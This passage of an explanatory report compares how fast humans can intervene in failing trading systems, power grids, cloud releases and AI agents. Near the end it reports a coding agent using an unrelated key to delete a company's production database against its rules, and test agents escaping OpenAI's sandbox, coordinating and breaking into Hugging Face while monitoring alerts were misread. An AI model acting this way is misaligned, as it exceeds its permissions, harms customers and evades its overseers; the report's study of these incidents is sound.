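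Nothing forced the trader to answer so fast. Under a consent rule, the order would have waited for approval, but the software made approving quicker than reading. More time to respond would not have fixed this. A single line with the correct total and the words "3,000 times your usual order" might have, although the trader also missed a correct total on the second pop-up.

### The monitors who were looking elsewhere

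Citigroup had staff to catch mistakes like this while an order was running. The desk responsible for the trader's orders was on scheduled leave that morning and had passed its work to another desk at 08:48, eight minutes before the order. Between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46, the system sent this second desk 284 alerts about unusually large orders, which the desk didn't escalate. When European share prices fell, its staff phoned other trading desks and read the news to find out why, and didn't at first connect the fall with Citigroup.

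Another team monitored for disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

Citigroup had faced a smaller version of this problem in 2018. A client wanted to move shares between banks, so Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares in a closing auction. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. The monitoring screen didn't rank alerts by size or urgency or show that the two orders belonged together. Staff saw that the purchase had been rejected and resubmitted part of it, but didn't see that the sale had been rejected until after the auction had closed. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

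In 2022 the trader found the mistake partly by luck, while checking at 09:07 that a junior colleague had recorded a trade correctly. The desk's position was $800 million in the wrong direction and growing. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the order, which stopped at 09:10:30. At the order's average pace, Citigroup would have sold about $300 million of shares in those three minutes.

Citigroup lost $48 million, much less than Knight, partly because its program was designed to sell slowly. The program spread each order over the rest of the day to avoid moving prices, so in nearly 14 minutes it sold $1.4 billion of the $189 billion it received, or less than 1%. The slow pace also gave the trader time to notice the mistake. Automatic controls helped by suspending orders worth $163 billion partway through execution.

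Another automatic control, which suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived, was set too loosely. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the percentage from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it for two years. The main European index fell just over 4% within five minutes of the order starting, so a 15% limit did little. The FCA found that a 5% limit would have reduced the amount sold.

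The simplest protection was a hard limit on the total value of an order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by the time of the mistake it was set at $4 billion. The London order was more than 100 times larger, so the same limit would have cancelled it before any person or program had to detect the mistake. Citigroup added the limit in London 11 days after the mistake.

### An exchange that stopped by accident

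An equipment failure can also stop a market. On 28 November 2025, a cooling failure at data centres run by CyrusOne forced CME to halt its futures and options markets. According to investingLive's *Ongoing issues have halted trade at the CME for an extended time* (2025), the last trades in S&P 500 and Nasdaq 100 futures took place at 03:44 GMT. CME said it would give details of the reopening when it had them.

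This was an equipment failure, unlike the price falls of 2010, and traders had no reopening time to plan around. A trader who wanted to sell a futures contract had to wait or find another way to protect herself while news that could change its value kept arriving. That risk hardly matters in a five-second pause, but over several hours, someone who already owns a contract could lose more from being unable to trade than she would have lost in a fast but open market.

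## Case reports: power grids and the seconds before a blackout

Operators can't safely pause a power grid while they find out what is wrong, as an exchange can pause trading. Investors still own their shares during a trading halt, and most can wait until the exchange reopens. But a blackout stops trains and water pumps, and restarting the grid can take most of a day. How long operators have to act depends on how quickly the grid drifts out of the range its equipment can tolerate.

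### Seconds stored in spinning machines

A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so power plants have to supply what customers use at every moment. In Europe the current alternates at 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz), and the heavy generators in gas, nuclear and hydroelectric plants turn in step with it. If one plant disconnects, customers keep using about as much power as before, and for the first few moments the missing power comes from the motion of the other generators. Those generators slow down as they lose energy, so the frequency falls.

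At first, the frequency falls by this many hertz each second:

*f* × lost power / (2 × stored kinetic energy)

Here *f* is the normal frequency. The factor of 2 is there because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed. Slowing from 50 Hz to 49 Hz reduces speed by 2% but releases about 4% of the stored energy.

Suppose a 50 Hz grid loses 1,800 megawatts (MW), the output of one or two very large reactors. If its spinning machines store 200,000 MW-seconds of energy, the frequency falls by 50 × 1,800 / 400,000, or 0.225 Hz a second, and takes about 4.4 seconds to drop by 1 Hz. If they store only 60,000 MW-seconds, it falls by 0.75 Hz a second and takes about 1.3 seconds. Stored energy can be this low when solar panels and wind turbines supply most of the grid's power, because they connect through electronics and usually add little or no spinning energy.

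Both times assume that nothing on the grid responds. In practice, some plants raise their output automatically within seconds, and many motors use less power as they slow down. But nobody could count on a person to respond in time. To give an operator one minute before the frequency had dropped by 1 Hz, the grid would need 2.7 million MW-seconds of inertia, more than 13 times the higher figure.

### Refusals that engineers make beforehand

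Grids therefore rely on protective relays, devices that measure voltage, current or frequency and open a switch when the reading passes a limit. An engineer chooses the limit, and often how long the reading must stay beyond it. On the ten-level scale, a relay is at level 7 or higher, since operators find out only after it has acted. The engineer who set the limit did refuse on their behalf, but months or years earlier and without knowing the circumstances.

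Automatic load shedding works the same way. It cuts off some customers to save the rest of the grid, and engineers decide in advance which customers go first and at what frequency. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), a report by Spain's grid operator, lists the steps used in Spain. At 49.5 Hz, relays disconnect pumps that push water uphill into reservoirs, and at 49.3 Hz, more of these pumps. From 49 Hz down, they disconnect factories and neighbourhoods.

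The pumps are disconnected first because pumping water can be delayed. On the day named in the report's title, the first step disconnected about 2,000 MW. In the example with 60,000 MW-seconds, the frequency would reach 49.5 Hz after two thirds of a second, and disconnecting 2,000 MW of pumps would more than make up for the 1,800 MW of lost supply.

This works if the trouble is the kind that the engineers expected. In Spain and Portugal it wasn't.

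### Half an hour of warning about something else

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, more than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. The European association of grid operators, ENTSO-E, set up an expert panel to investigate. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel had 49 members, and its chairs came from two unaffected grid operators. It published its final report in March 2026.

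At 12:03, half an hour before the collapse, the voltage and power flows in Spain began to swing back and forth about 0.6 times a second, and they continued to do so for nearly five minutes. Red Eléctrica suspects that a solar plant in the province of Badajoz caused this. At 12:19 a slower swing began, in which large parts of the European grid moved against each other.

Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure. They switched on extra power lines, reduced Spain's exports, and set the direct-current link between the two countries to send a constant 1,000 MW to France. The swings also pulled the voltage down, so Red Eléctrica disconnected some of its shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage.

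The swings stopped, but these measures all tended to raise the voltage. A surplus of reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing any work, raises the voltage. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, and shunt reactors absorb it. By 12:22 Spain had more lines in service, less power flowing through them and fewer reactors connected, and the voltage was climbing.

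The operators noticed and began reconnecting reactors. They also looked for a gas-fired plant in the south that could help hold the voltage steady. The plant they chose needed an hour and a half to start, but the blackout came about ten minutes later. To have it running by 12:32, they would have had to request it at about 11:00, an hour before the first large swing.

Red Eléctrica had an earlier opportunity to act. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), which presents the panel's first findings, reports that a generating unit in Andalusia became unavailable the evening before. Another unit replaced it overnight. On the morning of the 28th, Red Eléctrica ran its security assessments and concluded that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day.

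It is hard to say how much one more plant would have helped. Several of the conventional plants that were running absorbed less reactive power than Spanish rules required, and the rules set no financial penalty for falling short.

### Twenty-seven seconds

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides summarising the report, and Power Magazine's account give the final sequence.

| Time | What happened |
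|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | The voltage rises quickly; large solar and wind plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Plants in five provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
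| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current links to France and Morocco are gone |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the grid collapses |

Solar and wind plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that, at a typical setting, a plant absorbs about one unit of reactive power for every five units of ordinary power it produces, so the 500 MW reduction in output removed about 100 megavars of absorption when the grid needed more.

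The transformer near Granada disconnected because a relay measured too high a voltage. The plants behind it had been absorbing 165 units of reactive power, and when they stopped, the voltage on the main grid there rose from about 418 to 424 kilovolts. That pushed other plants closer to their limits. When they disconnected too, the voltage rose again.

An operator who saw the Granada trip had 19 seconds before the next one to recognise the start of a chain reaction, choose the right shunt reactors and switch them on. Reactors were available, because only 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. But according to Albustami and Taha, the panel found manual control too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only equipment that responds automatically, such as generators that regulate voltage, could have limited the rise.

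The reactors were in effect under a consent rule, and the voltage kept rising while they waited for a person to act.

### Relays that acted too soon

Some of the relays did not have to trip when they did. Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its main grid, while most of continental Europe kept to 420 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so there was almost no gap between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which plants could disconnect. At one of the Badajoz sites, the last reading before the trip was 434 kV.

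Red Eléctrica stresses a Spanish rule requiring generators to withstand 440 kV for at least 60 minutes. If all the plants had done so, the operators might have had time to connect the remaining reactors. Instead, some relays tripped below the required voltage, and others tripped without a delay to let a brief spike pass. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that at least ten of the trips violated the applicable requirements.

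Red Eléctrica has an interest in blaming the plants, because it was responsible for the reactors and for deciding how many conventional plants to run. The panel's list of causes includes failings on both sides. The plant owners had some excuse, because the limits apply where a plant joins the main grid, but many relays measured the voltage further inside the plant, where it can be higher and can damage equipment. Red Eléctrica itself suspects that transformers didn't adjust quickly enough to keep the two voltages close.

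Like the trading firms' automatic stops in May 2010, each relay in Spain protected its owner but harmed everyone else, because it removed reactive absorption that the other plants depended on.

### Why load shedding made the voltage worse

Load shedding helps when a grid has too little power and its frequency is falling. By 12:33:19 the Iberian grid was in that state, and the relays disconnected pumps and then customers as planned. But the grid's voltage was also too high, and disconnecting customers raises it further, because their equipment no longer absorbs reactive power and the lines that served them carry less current. Red Eléctrica reports that the shedding spread the voltage problem from the south to the northern half of the country, so a measure meant to restore the frequency pushed more generators off the grid.

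Cutting off neighbourhoods was also less effective because it disconnected their rooftop solar panels, and because the direct-current link kept sending 1,000 MW to France. The operators had fixed the link's output half an hour earlier to calm the swings.

More inertia, the resistance to changes in frequency that spinning machines provide, wouldn't have saved the grid either. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step "even with significantly higher inertia values". The frequency formula does describe the very end, after the loss of generation had already settled the outcome. By Red Eléctrica's figures, the frequency was 48.46 Hz when the last alternating-current lines to France disconnected and 47.79 Hz when a nuclear plant shut down 1.1 seconds later. That fall of about 0.6 Hz a second is between the rates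 in the two worked examples.

Red Eléctrica argues that no protection system could reliably cut off the south to save the rest of the grid, because lines connect the regions in many places and nobody could know beforehand which plants and customers would end up on each side.

In Spain's blackout of 28 April 2025, the voltage was more than 10% above its normal level for only 16 seconds. That was too short to count as a voltage violation on Europe's scale for classifying incidents, which includes a high voltage only if it lasts more than 30 seconds, according to a passage from the panel's report reproduced in the blog post *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

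### Texas: four minutes, used in time

In February 2021, people kept the main Texas power grid from collapsing. Extreme cold froze gas wells and power plants across the state while demand for heating rose. Plants failed one after another over several hours, so the shortage grew gradually, and ERCOT, the grid's operator, could anticipate it.

American grids run at 60 Hz. Early on 15 February the frequency in Texas fell below 59.4 Hz and stayed there for four minutes and 23 seconds. After nine minutes, many of the remaining generators could have disconnected to prevent damage. ERCOT's operators had already begun ordering local utilities to cut power to customers, and they kept ordering larger cuts until the frequency recovered. By about 2 a.m. they had ordered cuts of 10,500 MW.

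Trained people with an instruction ready to send can realistically act in four or five minutes. The operators didn't have to find out what was wrong, because the one remedy for falling frequency on a grid that is short of power is to cut off customers. The utilities already had lists of whom to cut off.

At the worst point, ERCOT had ordered 20,000 MW of cuts, and the orders lasted almost three days. Millions of homes lost power in freezing weather, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm. Utilities also cut power to gas facilities that nobody had registered as critical, which reduced the fuel supply to power plants. A total blackout would almost certainly have been worse, since restarting the whole grid could have taken weeks.

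### 2003: an hour that nobody knew about

On 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, had much more time than the operators in Texas. At 2:14 p.m. the alarm software in their control room stopped working. The screens still showed data, but no alarm sounded when something changed, and nobody told the operators that the alarms had failed.

Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major power lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines. When a neighbouring utility phoned about a fault, the operators saw no alarm for it and had little reason to think their own grid was in trouble. Shortly before 4:06, a relay disconnected another major line, after which the failure spread too fast for anyone to stop. Within about seven minutes, some 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power.

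A joint US-Canadian task force concluded that cutting off 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before that last line failed could have prevented the blackout, which cut off more than 40 times as much. The operators had the authority to make the cut and an hour to do it, but they didn't know they needed to.

An alarm that fails silently is especially dangerous because operators can mistake the silence for normal conditions. Knight Capital's staff at least had 97 emails they could have read. At FirstEnergy, a simple signal sent every minute while the alarm program was running would have shown operators that the program had failed as soon as the signal stopped.

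### Gaining time before the trouble starts

Reserves that respond automatically can give operators more time. If batteries on the same 60,000 MW-second grid replace all 1,800 MW of the lost power after half a second, the frequency falls by about 0.4 Hz and stops at 49.6 Hz, just above the point where Spain would start disconnecting pumps. Doubling the stored energy without adding batteries would only increase the time the frequency takes to fall by 1 Hz, from 1.3 seconds to 2.7. Stored energy gives the batteries time to start, and the batteries then keep replacing the lost power for minutes or hours, long enough for a person to find a replacement plant.

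The equivalent for voltage is spare capacity to absorb reactive power, and it has to be near the plants that need it. Power Magazine reports that in the panel's simulations a larger reserve of this kind could have prevented the Iberian cascade. The panel's main recommendations on voltage are:

- Solar and wind plants should adjust their reactive power to the voltage wherever possible, instead of to their own output.
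- Grid operators should switch shunt reactors automatically.
- Operators should be able to see in real time how much reactive reserve they have left.
- Spain should keep its main grid between 380 and 420 kV, which would restore the gap between permitted voltages and those at which plants disconnect.

The last of these leaves more room for the voltage to rise before the first relay acts and does not require new, faster equipment.

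Albustami and Taha propose a way to get a warning while conditions still look normal. Their program takes the current state of the grid and a list of possible events, such as a plant disconnecting or an operator switching a line. For each event, it calculates how the voltage would change at every relay before slower controls could respond, and which relays would then disconnect more plants. It also searches for the cheapest fast action that would keep the voltage below the relays' limits. On simulated grids, including one with 2,000 connection points that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, the program flagged every event that set off further disconnections before slower controls could respond.

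Those tests compared the program with simulations, and it would be harder to use on a real grid. Red Eléctrica couldn't see the output of rooftop solar systems, many of which probably disconnected in the last minute before the blackout. Operators would also need to act on a warning while every voltage was still within its limits. If the program warned them on many ordinary days, they might learn to ignore it.

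Automatic controls can also be too quick. According to slides by Cambridge's Energy Policy Research Group, EPRG (2026), the transformers that adjust voltage have built-in delays so that they don't react to every small change. Those delays contributed to the slow response in Spain. An automatic switch for shunt reactors with no delay might have connected and disconnected them with every swing after 12:03, each of which took less than two seconds. A switch that followed a ten-second average would have ignored both kinds of swing and still had most of the minute before the Granada trip in which to act. Whether it would have acted depends on the voltage limit someone had set for it.

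The panel's recommendations are voluntary, and checking whether anyone follows them is outside its mandate.

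## Case reports: computer networks, software updates and AI agents

In the Spanish blackout, each plant that disconnected raised the voltage for the others, and the failure took less than half a minute. Computer networks can fail faster because their owners use central systems that send the same file to thousands of machines within seconds. If the file is bad, the machines fail together.

Companies release code and configuration differently. A careful company releases new code, the program itself, to a few machines first. Configuration is the data a running program reads, such as a list of known attacks or a limit on how much a customer may use. It changes far more often than code, and some of it is useful only if it arrives quickly. An engineer or another program therefore writes a change once in a central store, which copies it to every machine, and the programs there start using it immediately.

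Nobody at the receiving end approves the file, and it does nothing visible until a program reads it. Suppose a bad file reaches 10,000 machines in ten seconds and crashes them all, and an alarm reaches an engineer two minutes later. The engineer never had a chance to refuse the file and can only repair the damage.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page run by a company that rents computing power from Google, contains Google's full report on the outage. The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks each request to Google's services, for example to see whether a customer has used up its quota.

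On 29 May Google added a new kind of quota check and released the code region by region. The code ran only when a policy used the new check, and none did yet, so it was in place for up to two weeks without running. Knight Capital's staged installation had failed to reveal a mistake for much the same reason.

At about 10:45 a.m. California time on 12 June, a policy change containing blank fields entered the database. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. The new code could not handle blanks, so Service Control crashed in every region, restarted, read the same data and crashed again.

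The bad data had reached every region within seconds. Engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten, but the off switch for the new check wasn't ready to send out until about 25 minutes after the start and didn't reach every region until 40 minutes after it.

Some of the largest regions took even longer to recover because all the copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they had to read. If 1,000 copies each wait a random time of up to 100 seconds before sending a request, the database receives about ten requests a second instead of 1,000 in the same second. Google hadn't built in such a delay, so its engineers had to hold back the restarts themselves, and one region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover.

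Google didn't notify customers until about an hour after the crashes began, because its public status service was down too. Ventrata, a customer, started investigating 42 minutes after the crashes began, when Google had already finished distributing the off switch. Ventrata needed another 18 minutes to identify Google as the cause. Some other customers also lost their monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

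Google froze changes to Service Control and promised to copy such data in steps, with enough time between them to detect problems, even when the business wants the data everywhere at once. It also promised to release new features switched off, and to let requests through when a check malfunctions. For quotas, letting requests through does little harm, since at worst some customers use more than they should for an hour.

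### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's machines sit between websites and their visitors, passing on pages and blocking attacks. One of its services uses a machine-learning model to score each request for signs that it comes from a bot, and a file lists the traits the model uses. According to Cloudflare's (2025) timeline of its outage, a database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to its whole network.

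At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions on the database, and the query began to return duplicate rows. The program reading the file normally received about 60 traits and had room for 200. It now received more than 200 and crashed. From 11:28, visitors to customers' sites saw error pages.

An automated test detected the fault at 11:31, and an engineer was investigating a minute later, but finding the cause took two hours. The engineers were updating the database gradually, and only the updated parts produced bad files. Every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one, so it kept recovering and failing again, which looked to the team like an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, went down too, and some of the team thought an attacker was targeting the network and the page.

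The database was updated in stages, but the files generated from it went to every machine at once, so the stages didn't limit the damage. With half the database updated, each new file had an even chance of bringing the network down. The stages also made the fault harder to trace, because an intermittent fault is harder to connect with any one change.

By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the file was the cause. They stopped the production of new files at 14:24 and had a good one in place by 14:30, just over three hours after sites began failing. Replacing the file took only the last six minutes of that time. Restarting the remaining services took until 17:06, and for part of that period a backlog of login attempts overloaded Cloudflare's control panel.

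Cloudflare also describes what different parts of its network did without a usable file. Machines running an older version of the software gave every request a score of zero, which would have made customers who block bots turn away real visitors. A service that controls logins to companies' internal applications refused most new users, which was inconvenient but let in nobody unauthorized. Google's rule of letting requests through would be dangerous for a login check, so designers must choose the default separately for each kind of check.

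Cloudflare listed four repairs, including checking its own files as strictly as it checks users' input and adding more global kill switches. None was a staged release of the bot file. Cloudflare stresses that the file has to go out quickly because attackers change their tactics quickly, but a five-minute cycle leaves time for a short trial. Cloudflare could send each file to 1% of its machines for one minute and stop the release if those machines crashed.

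### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the software went to CrowdStrike's own staff first, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Files describing new attack techniques skipped these stages.

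CrowdStrike released one of these files at 04:09 UTC on 19 July. The software on customers' machines supplied 20 values to compare with such a file, but this file required a 21st. Four earlier files of the same type had worked because they accepted anything in that position. CrowdStrike's checking program was also written for 21 values, so it passed the file. Windows computers that loaded it crashed.

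CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Its preliminary review doesn't record when anyone first noticed the crashes. The release came just after midnight in New York and early in the afternoon in Sydney, so many American office computers were probably switched off and escaped. Machines that connected only after the withdrawal were safe.

Withdrawing the update couldn't repair a computer that had already crashed. The bad file was on its disk, and the security software loads early when Windows starts, so the computer could crash again before it fetched the corrected version. In many cases somebody had to start the machine in a special mode and delete the file by hand. By 29 July, ten days after the release, the number of Windows machines online was back to about 99% of its usual level, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

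CrowdStrike now tests every new file, sends it to a small "canary" group, and then releases it to successively larger groups. After each step it waits and collects data on how the machines are running. Customers can also choose where and when they install the files. A hospital could install each file immediately on its reception computers and a day later on those in its operating theatres. For that day the theatre computers would lack protection against the newest attacks, but a bad file would reach them only if nobody had noticed the crashes at reception.

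| | Google Cloud | Cloudflare | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the fault spread | Worldwide within seconds | To the whole network, with a new file every five minutes | To Windows machines that were online and fetched the file during 78 minutes |
| First notice | Within 2 minutes | 3 minutes after the first errors | Time not published |
| Faulty change disabled or replaced | After 40 minutes | After 3 hours 2 minutes | After 78 minutes |
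| Recovery | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes in the slowest region | 5 hours 38 minutes | About 99% of machines by 29 July |
| Main change afterwards | Copying data in steps, features off by default (promised) | Stricter checks, more kill switches (planned) | Staged releases, customer choice |

### What a staged rollout catches

Suppose a company sends a new file to 1% of its million machines and waits half an hour before sending it to the rest. If the file crashes every machine that receives it, 10,000 go down and 990,000 are safe, as long as the release stops there. A program can act as a circuit breaker and stop the release when too many machines fail, so no engineer has to be awake. It needs to count machines that stop responding as failures, because a crashed computer may not send an error report.

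Detecting rare faults requires a larger first group. If a file crashes one machine in 1,000, a random group of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one that crashes, and a random group of 5,000 has a 99% chance. A company that tests a file only on its own office computers may still miss a fault that affects old equipment in hospitals.

A longer wait helps only if the machines use the new feature in the meantime, as Google's two-week wait showed. Waiting also delays urgent updates. If a company releases a file to 1%, 10%, 50% and then all of its machines, with half an hour between steps, the last half of them wait 90 minutes. That is acceptable for a new menu, but it may be too long for a file that describes an attack already under way. Some developers wait several days before installing newly published software packages.

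### The PocketOS database, April 2026

A company can slow down its own release system, but AI agents often work through connections that companies built for scripts, and those connections carry out any request that comes with a valid key.

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, published the first account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a mismatch between login credentials. It then found a key in an unrelated file and used it to send one request to Railway, the company that hosted the database, to delete a storage volume that held PocketOS's real customer data.

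Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. He is the only source for that figure, but Railway confirms that a single request was enough. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes for Railway that the deletion ran immediately and that customers could not undo it. Nobody at PocketOS was watching, so nobody could have refused the deletion in those nine seconds. On the ten-level scale, the agent was at level 7 or higher, where people find out afterwards.

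Crane told Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a delay of an hour would probably have saved the database. Instead, rental firms spent Saturday meeting customers whose bookings they couldn't see, while Crane rebuilt records from payments and calendars. The only backup he could restore was three months old, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered it, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reported. The title of Crane's post therefore overstates the loss, although the deletion did disrupt his customers' weekend.

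Railway already had a 48-hour delay before deletion, but it applied only to people using the company's website, who may well hesitate before they click. Requests from programs, which act in milliseconds, ran at once. Railway knew about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum, an employee told a customer whose volume had disappeared on 13 April that the delay covered only deletions made through the website.

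Railway's *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) confirms that deletions requested by programs now wait 48 hours too. Railway also notifies customers. When the customer meirelon reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that deletions weren't working, Railway replied that the volume was in its 48-hour wait and that it had emailed a link to cancel the deletion. The customer had mistaken the delay for a failure and kept repeating the request, which an agent could easily do as well.

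The 48-hour wait can also run out over a weekend. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the wait ends at 5 p.m. on Sunday, so a company that is closed until Monday misses its chance to undo the deletion unless somebody reads the email at home. The delay also causes problems for customers who meant to delete a volume. *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* describes a customer who couldn't reinstall a service because the old volume still counted towards the account's limit and there was no way to force the deletion.

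A limit set in advance could have stopped the request without any delay. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete volumes. He says Railway offered no way to restrict keys. Abdelwahab says narrower keys existed, but the option wasn't obvious when creating a key. Railway would presumably have rejected the request if the key had been valid only for the test environment, since the volume also served the real business.

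Crane also wants every destructive request to need a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. This consent rule would need a separate channel because an agent can supply the word "DELETE" itself if a program asks for it over the connection the agent is already using. Written instructions hadn't protected PocketOS either. The agent had a rule against destructive commands that the user hadn't asked for, and afterwards it listed the rules it had broken. That list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

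### Hugging Face, July 2026

Crane found out within minutes but had no time to refuse. In July 2026, OpenAI had days to stop its agents but didn't recognise what they were doing. It was testing, inside an environment meant to keep them off the internet, how well they could attack computer systems, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI later published a technical report with a timeline. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from OpenAI's records. Its three writers are outside researchers, two at METR and one at Redwood Research, organisations that study risks from AI. Hugging Face's own dates come from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

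| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity; staff on call trace it to a test and advise that they don't need to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal system, and disconnects it |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems, and their activity peaks |
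| 12 July | Activity falls |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its tests with the intrusion and stops them |

The activity outside OpenAI lasted about five days, including two inside Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's first alert came two weeks before the agents entered those systems, and its staff made the connection a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. The alert on 19 July came from activity inside OpenAI's own research systems and wasn't about Hugging Face.

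The staff on call could have stopped the intrusion by ending the test on 27 June, and OpenAI could have stopped it by keeping the tests off after 5 July. Hugging Face could act only once it noticed the intruders, and OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face's security team with detecting and stopping them. Wijk and colleagues also attribute the fall in activity to the end of many of the agents' runs by the morning of 12 July, including those of the agents they identified as coordinating the attack. Part of the intrusion therefore stopped because the tests ended, and longer tests might have left Hugging Face with more activity to stop.

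Hugging Face's records contain 17,613 agent actions over five days, or about one every 25 seconds. No approver could have judged each one, but a single decision to end the tests would have prevented the remaining actions. The agents' speed was therefore not the main obstacle to stopping them.

The staff on call traced the first alert to the test but misjudged how serious it was. OpenAI says its incident response leaders didn't yet understand the significance of the agents' communication with one another. An internal team had seen agents breaking their limits as early as 26 May. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of these early signals could have led to an earlier response.

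The mistake is easier to understand because the test asked agents to attack computers. Monitoring tools will report attacks during such a test, and a responder may assume they are part of it. An alarm for any agent that reached a machine outside the test would be easier to interpret, because the agents had no legitimate reason to be there.

OpenAI stopped the tests the same day it made the connection. Shutting down everything that used the same family of models took until 23 July, and on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down one more copy.

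OpenAI has an automatic reviewer that checks agents' actions in its products, but the agents in this test ran without it. Afterwards, OpenAI ran the reviewer on some of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged many dangerous actions. OpenAI chose those records knowing that something had gone wrong in them, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise in an ordinary week of attack tests. The flags would also have helped only if somebody had treated them more seriously than the alert of 27 June.

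## Measured effects of trading halts

US exchanges have halted trading by rule since 1988, so economists can study real halts as well as models of them. As with CME's five-second pause in 2010, it is hard to know what would have happened without the halt. On the Tokyo Stock Exchange, shares whose trading pauses at the opening are more volatile over the next half hour than shares that open normally. But shares usually pause because of big news overnight, and they would probably have been volatile anyway. Much of the disagreement about the effects of halts comes from the different ways researchers account for this problem.

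### The US rules

The market-wide rule compares the S&P 500 index with its close on the previous day.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | All share trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% | All share trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

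The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote at the SEC's request, describes the rule and its history.

Exchanges and regulators have raised or lowered the thresholds after each crisis. After the 1987 crash, exchanges agreed to stop trading for an hour if the Dow Jones index lost 250 points, then about 12%, and for two hours if it lost 400. Share prices rose so much that by October 1997 even a higher threshold of 350 points was a fall of only 4.5%. Trading stopped on 27 October 1997, though the market had fallen as much on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges switched to thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30% the next year. The Dow fell about 9% in the flash crash of May 2010, just short of the lowest threshold, so regulators approved the present levels in 2012.

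The S&P 500 hardly moves when one company's shares collapse, so single shares have their own rule. *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) describes its two versions. From June 2010, trading in a share paused for five minutes if its price moved more than 10% within five minutes. From April 2013, exchanges gradually replaced this with "limit up-limit down", which sets a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others. It is wider for shares priced at $3 or less, and for some shares during the last 25 minutes of the day. Exchanges may not execute trades outside the band, and if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. If a large company's share has averaged $40, it can trade only between $38 and $42, which prevents stop-loss orders from selling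 it for a cent, as some orders did in 2010.

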